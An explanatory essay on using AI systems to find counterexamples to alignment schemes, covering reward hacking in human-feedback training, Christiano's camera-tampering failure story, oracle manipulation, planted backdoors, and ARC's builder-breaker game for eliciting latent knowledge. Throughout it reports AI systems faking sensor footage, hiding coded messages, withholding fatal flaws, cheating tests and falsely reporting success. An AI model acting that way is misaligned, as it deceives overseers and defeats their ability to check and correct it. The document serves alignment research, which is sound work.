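# Asking AI for counterexamples to human-proposed alignment schemes

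## What is requested from the AI, and why a failure instead of a design

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Much of what they produce is alignment schemes, which are proposed ways of training or arranging an AI system, each with a claim that the result will behave as intended. Researchers often have to judge a scheme on paper, because the systems it is meant for do not exist yet or because a failed trial on a very capable system could do serious harm. So they look for a counterexample, which is a specific situation that meets the scheme's assumptions and in which the scheme gives a bad result.

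People have mostly looked for counterexamples themselves. They can also give the scheme to an AI system, ask it for a counterexample, check its answer, and repair or drop the scheme if the counterexample holds up. The AI is most useful when it notices things the researchers miss, but that is also when they are least able to supervise it. They also cannot assume that it is aligned, because they are still looking for a scheme that would make it so.

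### A scheme and its failure

The most familiar scheme is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on human ratings. People score or compare the model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements. Training then pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted scores. The claim is that a system that earns high ratings will do what people want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) still describe this method and its relatives as central to alignment in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

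Its best-known weakness is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what was wanted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes ratings as a proxy for helpfulness, just as passing tests is a proxy for working code. A model can improve its ratings without becoming more helpful. *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, a 2022 call for research problems from the research organisation Ought, gives a small example. Suppose the reward model has seen a certain word in only a few summaries, and raters happened to like all of them. The reward model may then give a high score to any summary that contains the word, and the model in training will learn to use the word everywhere.

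Something close to this has happened in released systems. In its full report, MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retells OpenAI's account of how models learned in training to mention creatures, OpenAI fine-tuned new models on their outputs, and several models ended up fixated on creatures. Telling a model to behave does little to fix such problems. In figures from the same report, the rate of reward hacking on one task was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

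To see how the same scheme could have worse results than creatures in the wrong place, Paul Christiano (2021) described a simplified version of it in *My research methodology*. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment. In his version, an AI sees the world through cameras, and a model predicts the video that would follow from any course of action. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI searches for the plan whose video has the highest predicted rating.

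Suppose the predicting model is more accurate about the world than the raters are. Some plans then gain influence in ways that the model represents but people can't see. A plan might open a security hole by changing a few configuration files, and enlist an outside attacker with an innocent-looking email. It can use that influence to make the cameras show false footage. The footage can look better than any real future, so the search picks the plan that produces it.

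Christiano did not know whether or when this would happen, but thought it "pretty likely eventually". The story contradicted nothing he knew about the world, which was enough to reject the scheme. Under this worst-case standard, a scheme is rejected if it fails in any plausible situation, however unlikely.

### An AI that only answers questions

The natural way to use an untrusted AI is as an oracle AI, which only answers questions and does not act in the world. LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who examined the idea at length with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

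An AI's answers can be dangerous because people act on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, argue that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through their answers, and that a very intelligent one might be good at it. To guard against this, they propose one oracle that chooses its answer as if it expected nobody to read it, and another that can transmit only a small amount of information.

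Both designs restrict the oracle, but the person asking can also restrict the question. That is the idea behind *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* (2022), a dialogue between its author and an imaginary friend. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The dialogue ranks requests by how easily an untrusted system could pretend to comply. A proof of a mathematical conjecture is hard to fake, and most other things are easier to fake.

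### From a complete design to a single failure

People would most like to ask an AI to write the source code of an aligned AI and make it as easy as possible to verify, but the answer to this request is among the easiest to fake. The dialogue's point is that a sufficiently capable system could predict what would look like a good answer, so the code would look convincing whether or not the system was on the user's side.

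Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) gives an example of what a reviewer could miss. Someone who controls only the randomness used in training can plant a hidden backdoor in a model. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick will find nothing wrong with the training code. If the code itself may be hostile, the reviewer also cannot just run it to see what happens. Leike, who was then at OpenAI and generally optimistic about AI-assisted research, grants that rewriting the code from scratch could be easier in such a case.

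An AI asked to design an alignment scheme can get it wrong without being hostile. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) predicts problems even without deliberate sabotage. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice, and some of the remaining errors will be of a kind no human colleague would make. For instance, an AI agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. The paper also cites figures for two models from earlier in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Someone who accepts a complete design therefore has to trust the AI's intentions, its competence and the whole argument that the design is safe.

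A partial tool requires less trust. Leike's example is a theorem prover, which receives a formal statement and returns a proof or a counterexample that a simple program checks. The user must trust the checker and the axioms and must have stated the right theorem, but how the prover found the proof doesn't matter.

A training method aimed at one measurable fault is also a partial tool, and AI systems are already good at devising such methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents propose and test methods against ten faults, including deception and flattery of the user. A separate program scored every attempt. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each but could not refine their ideas after seeing results. The authors caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs.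 Some resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others hid a step that broke the rules.

This result weakens the claim that people should never ask an AI for designs. Where a good score exists, they can ask for a design and use the score to judge it, but they then have to trust the score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the paper, calls its tests "only proxies" for misbehaviour in real use and warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Christiano's camera scheme is an example of such research, since no benchmark measures whether a future system will deceive raters who understand less than it does.

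The smallest request is for one counterexample. The AI returns a situation, and a person checks whether it meets the scheme's assumptions and whether the scheme gives a bad result in it. If both are true, the counterexample is valid whatever the AI's motives. The AI doesn't have to be thorough either. Leike argues that research assistants in general need not report every flaw they know of, as long as people have some other way to find the rest, and that people should discard whatever they cannot rigorously evaluate.

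People can restrict the AI's output further. The 2022 dialogue suggests that an AI reviewing code might be allowed only to mark suspicious passages and give examples of inputs that cause unintended behaviour, without any explanations. The imaginary friend objects that an example input can itself be text, and that pointing at one thing draws attention away from another.

That objection shows that the human still has to trust the AI's choice of what to report. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) discusses AIs that deliberately withhold good work they could do. Such an AI, asked to find failures in a scheme, could report a real but minor flaw and keep quiet about a fatal one. Repairing the minor flaw would do no harm in itself, but it would be harmful to then assume the scheme was safe because the AI had reported no other flaws.

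### Why one bad situation is enough

The AI is asked for failures instead of designs because a scheme's claim is harder to establish than to refute. The claim is that the result is acceptable in every situation that meets the scheme's assumptions. Establishing it requires covering all of those situations, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas one situation that meets the assumptions and ends badly is enough to refute it.

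Arithmetic has the same asymmetry. Suppose someone claims that 1,003 is a prime number, one with no divisors except 1 and itself. The reply "17 times 59 is 1,003" disproves the claim even if it comes from a liar or a random number generator, because anyone can check the multiplication. If the reply is "yes, it is prime", the listener has to trust the speaker or test the possible divisors.

The asymmetry has two limits. First, it holds only when a scheme is claimed to work in every situation. If the claim is only that the scheme usually works, one bad case doesn't refute it, and the question becomes how common such cases are. Second, the asymmetry concerns how much evidence is needed to settle the question, not how hard that evidence is to find. Checking a proposed divisor of a number hundreds of digits long is trivial, but finding one may be beyond any computer.

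### Where the proposal came from

The idea that an oracle could help with alignment is older than the language models that now make it practical. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) describes an oracle that would help researchers solve technical and conceptual problems in designing independent agents. The method of working by counterexample came from human researchers such as Christiano, who alternated between thinking of a scheme and thinking of a story about how it fails. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) turned this into a game between a "builder" who proposes schemes and a "breaker" who looks for counterexamples.

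Ought combined the two ideas in its 2022 call, which offered $200 to $2,000 for each well-specified task that an AI might do for alignment researchers. One sample task concerns ARC's problem of training a model to report what it knows about events that people cannot see. The researcher first asks for a new idea, and the reply is to favour a reporting model whose answers inform the reader about the world. The researcher then asks, "How could this idea fail?"

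Ought's example of good output is a small counterexample. Suppose the question is whether the dark side of the moon is hotter or cooler than usual right now, and the reader does not know the answer. An honest reporter gives the true answer, but a dishonest one can use "hotter" and "cooler" as a code for something else, such as whether a certain number inside the underlying model is above or below zero. The code may convey more information than the truth would, so the dishonest reporter could score better on the proposed measure.

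A commenter on the call went further and proposed that models search the existing literature on alignment for hidden errors. The AI would receive a text and return a shaky inference or an unnoticed implication, along with its location. One of the commenter's examples is the common argument that evolution "trained" humans to spread their genes, humans ended up wanting other things, and so developers must prevent the same drift in AI. The hidden implication is that developers would be preventing the process that gave rise to human values. The commenter expected the task to be very hard for the models of 2022, though easier than making original progress, and thought it worth reading thousands of false alarms to find one real error.

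### Two doubts

In 2022 researchers already disagreed about whether AI could help substantially with alignment, though Ought thought everyone would grant that it could help a little. Ought's call quotes Leike and Christiano, who were hopeful, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, who was not. Yudkowsky compared looking for a safely weak AI that does such strong work to "asking for nonwet water". Asking for a single counterexample is meant to require less of the AI, but it does so only if breaking a scheme takes less ability than building one. Christiano found it "often easier" to think of one failure story than to work out how an algorithm behaves in practice, but the schemes he was attacking turned out to have fairly visible flaws. If the last flaw in a good scheme is as hard to find as a divisor of an enormous number, an AI weak enough to be safe may not find it.

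The other doubt is whether people can recognise a valid counterexample when they have one. A counterexample to a scheme on paper is usually a story, which no one can check by calculation. Christiano once told a failure story in which an AI models the world atom by atom, then noticed that the story was impossible, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. That counterexample was spurious, but a more careful version seemed to survive. Christiano had written both versions and had every reason to test them honestly. A reviewer who receives such a story from an AI trained to be convincing has a harder job, and might reject a scheme that would have worked, or dismiss a real failure and keep the scheme.

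## The builder-breaker game, round by round

A failure story is easier to judge when someone has the job of objecting to it. ARC worked this way in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. ARC's researchers wrote both parts in several rounds between a builder and a breaker, all about a vault with a diamond in it.

### The vault

The vault is full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. People can watch the room through a camera, but they can't operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled robber, so they have an AI do it. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses recent footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. As in Christiano's camera scheme, the AI then carries out the actions whose video has the best predicted rating.

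The vault can fail the same way as that scheme. Some sequence of actions might replace the diamond with a fake or put a false picture in front of the camera, and the video would look perfect. More cameras might help, but ARC didn't want to rely on them. They could stop helping once the AI's plans became sophisticated enough, and people would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

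ARC would rather ask the AI what happened. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, something in its calculations must represent the theft. So ARC adds a reporter, a part that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People could then reject any plan for which the answer is no, even if they didn't understand how the tampering worked. The difficulty is training the reporter to give the true answer.

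### The five steps

Each round of the game goes as follows:

1. The builder proposes a strategy for training the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a way the world could be in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy should produce in that test case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. This may mean asking for more detail, pointing out an inconsistency, or arguing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

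If the builder wins the argument in step 5, the game goes back to step 2 and the breaker needs a new counterexample. If the breaker wins, the game goes back to step 1 and the builder needs a new strategy. In practice, ARC often returns to step 3 before going back to step 1, so the builder can revise the desired reporter, perhaps using an idea from the bad one.

The players leave out many details. The builder usually starts with a rough idea, and the breaker looks for a class-level counterexample, which defeats every strategy based on that idea. If the breaker has trouble, the builder adds details, which make the strategy easier to attack. Either player should be able to be more precise on request, and ARC treats a counterexample that nobody can make precise as a sign that the players have relied too much on intuition.

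ARC hopes the game will end with a strategy that seems to work on paper and is ready for experiments. The other possible ending is a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and makes the researchers doubt that ELK has a solution.

### Round one: train on the easy cases

The builder starts by training the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything it does. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that people always notice. People answer questions about what happened, and the reporter learns to give the same answers. The builder hopes that it will then answer honestly in cases that people can't follow. ARC found this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already represents what is going on, and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to put that into words.

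In the breaker's test case, the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Given the first part of the video and the planned actions, it calculates the probability of each value of the other variables, including the rest of the video. People in this test case also reason with a Bayes net, but theirs has different variables.

ARC agreed that a real neural network would be much messier than this, but the strategy still has to work in the test case because the case is neither contradictory nor physically impossible. ARC also thought it would be odd for a reporter to work with a messy predictor and fail with a tidy one.

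The builder now describes what a good reporter would do. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A good reporter would search the points for the diamond, set the person's variable to match, and answer from that variable. ARC calls this reporter the direct translator.

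The breaker's bad reporter takes the actions and the video, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. It uses none of the predictor's knowledge beyond the video. ARC calls it the human simulator.

Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake. The predictor's variables put the real diamond outside the building, but the video shows a diamond on the pedestal. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. The training data contain no such case, because people labelled only cases they understood. Their beliefs about those cases are true, so the two reporters give identical answers and have the same loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce. Training therefore doesn't favour the translator. If people mislabelled even a few cases, the simulator would have the lower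 loss, because it copies their mistakes.

The builder could still argue that training would happen to find the translator. But ARC thought it wasn't obvious which reporter training would find, and that was enough for the breaker to win the round without showing that the human simulator was more likely. If training did produce the simulator, the vault's AI would again have a reason to fool the camera, since the reporter would confirm anything a person would believe.

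### Round two: let a human set the traps

The builder now needs cases in which the observers are wrong but someone knows the truth. So a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and labels the result.

ARC imagines that the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and uses 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that predicts the observer's beliefs wrongly reports that the camera is fine, while the direct translator gives the correct answer.

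But the operator is still human and could explain the trick to the observer. The breaker therefore proposes a reporter that keeps the human picture of the world but reasons within it better than people do. It checks all hundred weaknesses and finds number 9. The breaker's first version of this reporter reasons perfectly, which would take far too much computation, so ARC settles for one that does the best inference it can from the predicted video.

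That version still defeats the strategy. If the predictor is right that the hacked camera will look normal, it must have identified the weakness the operator used, and the reporter can identify it too. The reporter is wrong only when the predictor misses that weakness, and then the direct translator is wrong as well. So the training data again give the translator no advantage.

The two reporters give different answers when the vault's AI uses facts that no human operator knows. For example, it might corrupt the computer's memory using a fact about transistors that depends on undiscovered physics. The translator would report the tampering, but the breaker's reporter would not, because nothing in the human picture of the world corresponds to the trick. The builder's new data dealt with tricks that people fail to think of, but not tricks they have no concepts for.

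### When better data runs out

The builder next suggests that AI assistants could teach people the missing science. ARC assumes for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, which is a large concession, but the breaker replies that training a network on a lot of data may take much less computation than gaining knowledge through anything that resembles science. ARC compares this to AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train than a stronger AlphaFold. ARC wants a scheme that needs only slightly more computation than the unaligned system it would replace, so assistants that need far more don't count as a solution.

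The builder then proposes that people adopt whichever picture of the world predicts the videos best. The breaker supposes that the best picture has no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so nobody could use it to label anything except the video.

ARC concluded that better data would not be enough, so it tried other ways to make training favour the translator, such as penalising reporters that are complicated or slow. The breaker replied with worlds in which simulating a person is simpler and faster than translating. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists nine properties drawn from the counterexamples found by January 2022. A new strategy had to work in a world with all nine, or its builder had to argue that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with each other.

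### Christiano's day-to-day process

In actual research, the turns are less orderly than in the game. In the essay that set out the method earlier in 2021, Christiano described keeping a stock of schemes and a stock of failure stories, and illustrated the process with three schemes.

The starting point was the human feedback scheme with the hacked cameras. To help people see what the cameras miss, iterated amplification gives them AI assistants that take over parts of the evaluation and point out overlooked consequences. In Christiano's failure story for it, the AI has knowledge that doesn't divide into parts. It finds a good model of physics by searching through many candidates during training, and no assistant can redo the search or take over a piece of it. People who use the model are again approving plans whose off-camera effects they cannot check, but if they refuse to use it, they fall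 behind competitors who do.

Imitative generalisation tries to avoid this by searching only among models that people can understand, for one that they find plausible and that lets them predict the data. In Christiano's story about how it fails, the AI models the world in terms of atoms and can predict the video directly from them. Adding facts about how the atoms relate to people or diamonds makes the model less probable without improving its predictions, so the search doesn't favour including them. The story needed a repair, but Christiano thought the repaired version could probably happen.

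He tests such stories by adding detail. In the hacked-camera story, for example, the AI's task could be to design a new computing cluster, and it could corrupt the benchmarks people use to estimate the cluster's performance. With each added detail, he might notice that the story makes no sense.

What he does next depends on where he is stuck:

- If he has no failure story for a family of schemes, he tries to tell one that defeats the whole family.
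- If he can't, he makes the algorithm more specific, which makes failures easier to find. If a precise algorithm still has no failure story, people should implement it and see how it works.
- If every scheme has a failure story, he tries to design a new scheme that handles the difficulties in those stories.
- If he can't think of a new scheme, he works out the stories in more detail to see whether they contradict anything he knows. This can lead him to adopt a new assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it.
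- If the stories survive that too, he tries to combine them into an argument that alignment is impossible.

Christiano also counts an impossibility argument as a success, because it would show what extra assumptions a working scheme needs. He put the chance of finding a scheme with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, but admitted that this was mostly intuition. He based it partly on the fact that problems in theoretical computer science surprisingly often end with either a solution or a clear reason why there is none.

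He also saw a weakness in that comparison. A computer scientist can completely write down a bad case, such as a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, but nobody can write down a whole world, so people can keep disagreeing about whether a failure story is plausible. Christiano thought this was usually a difference of degree. It is still a serious difference for someone who wants an AI to play the breaker, because a program can check the graph but not the story.

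### The prize contest

In early 2022 ARC invited the public to play the builder. A proposal could win $5,000 without solving ELK, as long as it handled every counterexample so far and forced the breaker to find a new one. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered that was either promising enough or took a new idea to break.

According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, eight people won a total of $70,000 for proposals among the first 30 submitted. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the final totals as 197 proposals received and $274,000 awarded. This comprised 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, and nobody won the $50,000 prize.

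Sixteen of the winning people and teams proposed versions of the same idea, which was to reward the reporter when its answers help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. True answers should help more than made-up ones. But a reporter can also help the other AI by hiding a code in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that people can't settle. ARC thought such codes were essentially always available, so it gave only an honourable mention to proposals with this weakness.

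The better versions limited the reporter to a few possible answers and required those answers to be consistent with each other. To defeat them, the breaker had to assume that the reporter could easily hide its message in its choice of an entire consistent story about the world. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded these versions prizes even though every proposal failed.

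Sam Marks won a prize for a different idea, a penalty on reporters whose answers change abruptly. In a hypothetical series of ten robberies, the thief puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, taking half as long each time. By the tenth robbery, the screen goes up between two frames, so the video shows nothing unusual. The direct translator reports all ten times that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports this for the first nine robberies and abruptly changes its answer on the tenth.

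The penalty works only if similar situations look similar inside the predictor. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. Adding "not" barely changes a sentence, but the new sentence can describe a completely different world, in which case an honest reporter's answers have to change abruptly.

ARC had already considered most of the approaches that people sent in. It sorted about 90% of the submissions into families with known counterexamples, so a few class-level counterexamples ruled out many proposals. But ARC was both the breaker and the judge, and it acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. The results are decent evidence that ELK is hard under the worst-case standard, but little evidence of how often these schemes would fail in practice.

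In 2023 ARC ran a contest with more precise questions. *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for solving either of two problems about matrices with missing entries. People could win as builders, with a fast algorithm, or as breakers, with a proof that the problem is too hard for any fast algorithm. Nobody sent a complete solution, but *Matrix completion prize results* lists three $500 awards for partial progress. ARC decided that the problems were hard and planned to relax the requirement that had led to them.

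### From failure stories to failure rates

When ARC published the ELK report, it hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, towards a solution or an understanding of why the problem is hard. Its work has become more mathematical since then, and from 2025 it has concentrated on using a model's internals to estimate how often the model will fail badly.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* starts with a simple alignment scheme. People build a detector that classifies a model's outputs as catastrophic or not, search for inputs that lead the model to produce outputs the detector flags, and train the model to stop producing them. A model smarter than the detector might fool it. Even with a perfect detector, catastrophic outputs might be too rare to find by running random inputs.

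Knowing the model's structure can help estimate the probability of rare cases. Suppose the detector goes off only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it directly would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

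ARC conjectures that something like this is possible for any network, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. If you run the network on N random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. According to the principle, a method that reasons from the network's structure can do at least as well in about the same time. The method may use an explanation of the structure that is roughly as long as the network's description, and people need not be able to understand the explanation.

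ARC found a counterexample to its own first statement of the principle, in which the "explanation" simply contains the answer. The revised statement requires good estimates on average over many randomly chosen versions of the question, so writing down one answer no longer helps.

ARC has shown that such methods can beat sampling for one kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple networks with random weights. Their method calculates the averages, correlations and more complex statistics of each layer from those of the previous layer, without running any inputs. They proved that, for sufficiently accurate estimates, it is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was sometimes more than 100 times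 better, and its advantage was larger for rarer events.

These networks were untrained, but a powerful AI will be a trained network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from 2026, describes ARC's plan for trained networks. ARC would watch the training process, record structure as it forms, use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and train the model to lower the estimate. In the builder-breaker game, the breaker has to describe a situation in which the scheme fails, whereas this estimate could reveal a danger even if nobody had found an input that causes it.

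The reason for watching training resembles a counterexample from the contest. Some contestants wanted to identify the human simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts human behaviour. The breaker answered with a simulator whose workings are so scrambled that nobody can recognise it. Most cryptographers believe a very strong form of scrambling is possible, and it would prevent anyone who inspects only the finished network from identifying the simulator. ARC hopes the structure will be easier to identify while training is still creating it.

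Much of the plan is still missing. ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. It has also spent little time on what the AI should be aligned to. ARC is giving low priority to a proposed tool for noticing when a model does well for the wrong reasons, and the account's author doubts that anyone there can explain how it would work.

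The estimation problem for random networks is defined precisely enough to give to AI. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms and encourages contestants to use language models. ARC judged the ELK proposals by argument, but in this contest a program scores each algorithm by its error, within a limit on computation. ARC warns that the code for measuring computation is "definitely hackable", so an AI trying to improve its score could cheat instead of finding a better algorithm.

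## What the breaker is given and which moves are allowed

In ARC's game, the builder and the breaker can clear up a misunderstanding by talking, and they are often the same few researchers. An AI breaker may get only a written request, so the request has to contain both the scheme and the rules for attacking it. If something is missing, the AI has to guess, and it may return a failure of a different scheme.

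### What the builder has to state

The breaker needs to know the procedure, the assumptions behind it, the behaviour the builder intends, and the result that would count as failure.

ARC set out most of the rules for ELK in an appendix to its report. The builder starts with an ordinary model's architecture, its loss and a method for reducing that loss, then supplies a changed architecture that can also answer questions and a changed training procedure. The new model must take about the same resources to train as the original, run about as fast and do the original task about as well. It also must not give an answer that it unambiguously knows is worse than another. So the breaker can win by showing that the model gives false answers or that honesty makes it too slow. In *My research methodology*, Christiano likewise rejects a scheme if it could be uncompetitive or "egregiously misaligned",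 meaning that the AI strategically deceives people and resists correction.

Failure is hard to define. In *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Katz and Lindell describe asking students what makes encryption secure. Students often answer first that nobody who sees the encrypted message can find the secret key, but a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message in plain text meets that definition. They may then answer that nobody can find the message, but this would allow a scheme to reveal 90% of it, which could include the salary in an employment contract. Cryptographers settled on the definition that an attacker can't calculate anything about the message from its encrypted form. A builder who defined failure in the vault as "the camera stops showing a diamond" would be making the students' mistake, because a theft hidden by a convincing fake would not count as a failure.

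The assumptions need the same care, since nobody can test or refute a vague one. Katz and Lindell point out that a cryptographer could always make the proof trivial by assuming that the scheme itself is secure. Cryptographers don't accept this, and prefer simple assumptions that people have tried to refute for years. In the vault example, the equivalent would be to assume that training produces the direct translator, which is what the builder is supposed to show.

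AI companies rarely give a breaker a specific proposal to attack. Some safety researchers complain that the companies have no specific plan for aligning much more capable systems and mostly hope to fix problems as they come up. This is reasonable in principle, because many fields make progress this way, but it leaves critics with nothing specific to disprove. Critics also struggle to demonstrate flaws in methods that work on current models and might fail only on smarter ones, because any demonstration relies on an analogy between the two.

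Outside assessments give the complaint some support. Euronews (2025) reported in December that independent analysts had looked at eight major companies and found no testable plan for keeping human control at any of them. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), none of nine companies scored above D+ for existential safety, and six got an F. These grades are expert judgements and cover more than how specific a company's plan is.

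A breaker can still challenge a plan to fix problems as they appear. Such a plan works only if serious problems show up before they do irreversible harm, and early enough for people to fix them. Once someone has written that assumption down, the breaker can challenge it like any other. ARC objects that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, without leaving time to develop a new one.

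### What counts as a break

For ELK, ARC requires the breaker to argue three things:

1. The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
2. The model's answer is unambiguously wrong. Usually this means that the question is about something concrete that people can easily understand, such as whether the diamond is in the room.
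3. The model knows better. The breaker has the strongest case for this if the model correctly predicts what people will see after an event but denies that the event happened.

The breaker should choose an example in which the diamond is clearly gone, such as a thief quickly swapping it for a fake and running away with it. Replacing the diamond's atoms one by one over many years is not a suitable example, because people could argue about whether it is still the same diamond.

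The breaker can sometimes make an unclear case usable by changing the question. In ARC's example, someone secretly replaces a chair within a minute, one tiny piece at a time. People may disagree about whether it is the same chair, but the claim that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it is clearly false.

The model may also leave out things that people have no concepts for. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when someone asks him for a random number. ARC would accept "it was random" as an explanation, since people have no better account of how anyone picks a number. But if the machines make him say that Paris is the capital of France, "he learned it at school" would be a wrong explanation.

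The third condition is the hardest to pin down because ARC has no formal definition of knowledge, only a list of informal signs. For example, some feature of the model's calculations should reliably track the fact in question, and that feature should improve the model's performance on its original task. ARC grants that a breaker could satisfy the whole list and the builder could still argue that the model didn't really know the fact, in which case people have to judge who is right. This had not been much of a problem by the time of the report, because every scheme had failed in some case where the model's knowledge was not in serious doubt.

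### Moves that don't count

A reporter could say "banana" whenever the year is 2022 and answer every question correctly otherwise. If all the training data came from before 2022, this reporter would fit them perfectly. A breaker allowed to use examples like this would defeat any scheme that relies on training, because training data never cover every situation.

ARC doesn't consider such cases because it expects realistic regularisation to deal with them. Regularisation is the part of a training method that favours some models, typically simpler ones, over others that fit the data equally well. The banana rule makes the reporter more complicated without improving any of its answers in training. The human simulator is a much more serious candidate because it predicts what people would say, and people produced the training answers.

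This exclusion is an assumption about how training works, and it covers only rules that arise by accident. Someone who tampered with the training could plant a rule that takes effect in a certain year, like the hidden backdoor in Leike's example. If a scheme is meant to withstand sabotage, the builder should let the breaker use such rules.

The breaker can also always say that training missed some situation in which the AI does something terrible. That may be true, but the builder can't do much with it. A useful story explains what kind of model training produced, why that model did well in training, and why it causes harm in the new situation. One general way to start such a story, described in ARC's contest rules, is to assume that "you get what you train for". The breaker looks at the loss and imagines a model that deliberately chooses whatever output makes the loss smallest. The builder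 then has to explain why training wouldn't produce that model, or why the scheme would work even if it did.

The breaker doesn't have to describe the whole world. For example, it can leave out who is president, which almost certainly has no effect on whether a reporter is honest. The breaker can also leave relevant steps vague, as long as they could be made precise. ARC compares this to a mathematician who writes an informal proof and expects that it could be made formal.

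Builders in the contest had a similar choice. They could submit a vague idea with a new counterexample that defeated every version of it. If they had no counterexample, they needed at least one version that ARC could understand well enough to implement.

Christiano thinks a breaker can often make the important parts of a story completely precise. If the story is about an AI that reasons by logical deduction, the breaker may be able to specify the formal language, the order in which the AI searches for proofs, and a toy situation in which this leads to misalignment.

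### How likely a scenario has to be

Even a precise scenario can be far-fetched, so the players also need to agree on how much that matters. Under ARC's worst-case standard, even a far-fetched scenario counts if it is consistent and physically possible.

Many people told Christiano that the worst-case standard is impossible to meet, since any algorithm must fail under some conditions. In the comments on his essay, he compared egregious misalignment to what might happen when someone unzips a malicious file. Unzipping the file shouldn't let it record the user's keystrokes and send them to a remote server, and a programmer should be able to prevent this whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. He wouldn't expect a bridge to stay up in the worst case. So the standard makes sense if an AI that turns on its users is more like a security hole than a collapsing bridge, and Christiano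 says his view that it is rests partly on intuition. He also rules out some failure stories, such as those that work only because the AI is too weak to understand roughly what people want.

Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) describes a probabilistic version of the game. The builder can argue that a scheme will probably work, and the breaker still looks for counterexamples. A builder who thinks a counterexample is too unlikely to matter has to state an assumption that makes it unlikely.

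If an argument needs five independent assumptions and each is 95% likely, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. Demski also warns against dismissing counterexamples one at a time. A single scenario may be improbable, but if the breaker could obviously describe many others like it, the group may be too probable to ignore.

A builder can make up for doubtful assumptions with more than one argument. In Demski's example, three arguments for safety each use a different pair of three assumptions, so if any one assumption is false, one argument still holds. Demski adds that it is easy to inflate the number of arguments by accepting weak ones. Alex Turner's more basic objection was that repeatedly planning around speculative dangers can lead researchers away from the most promising schemes.

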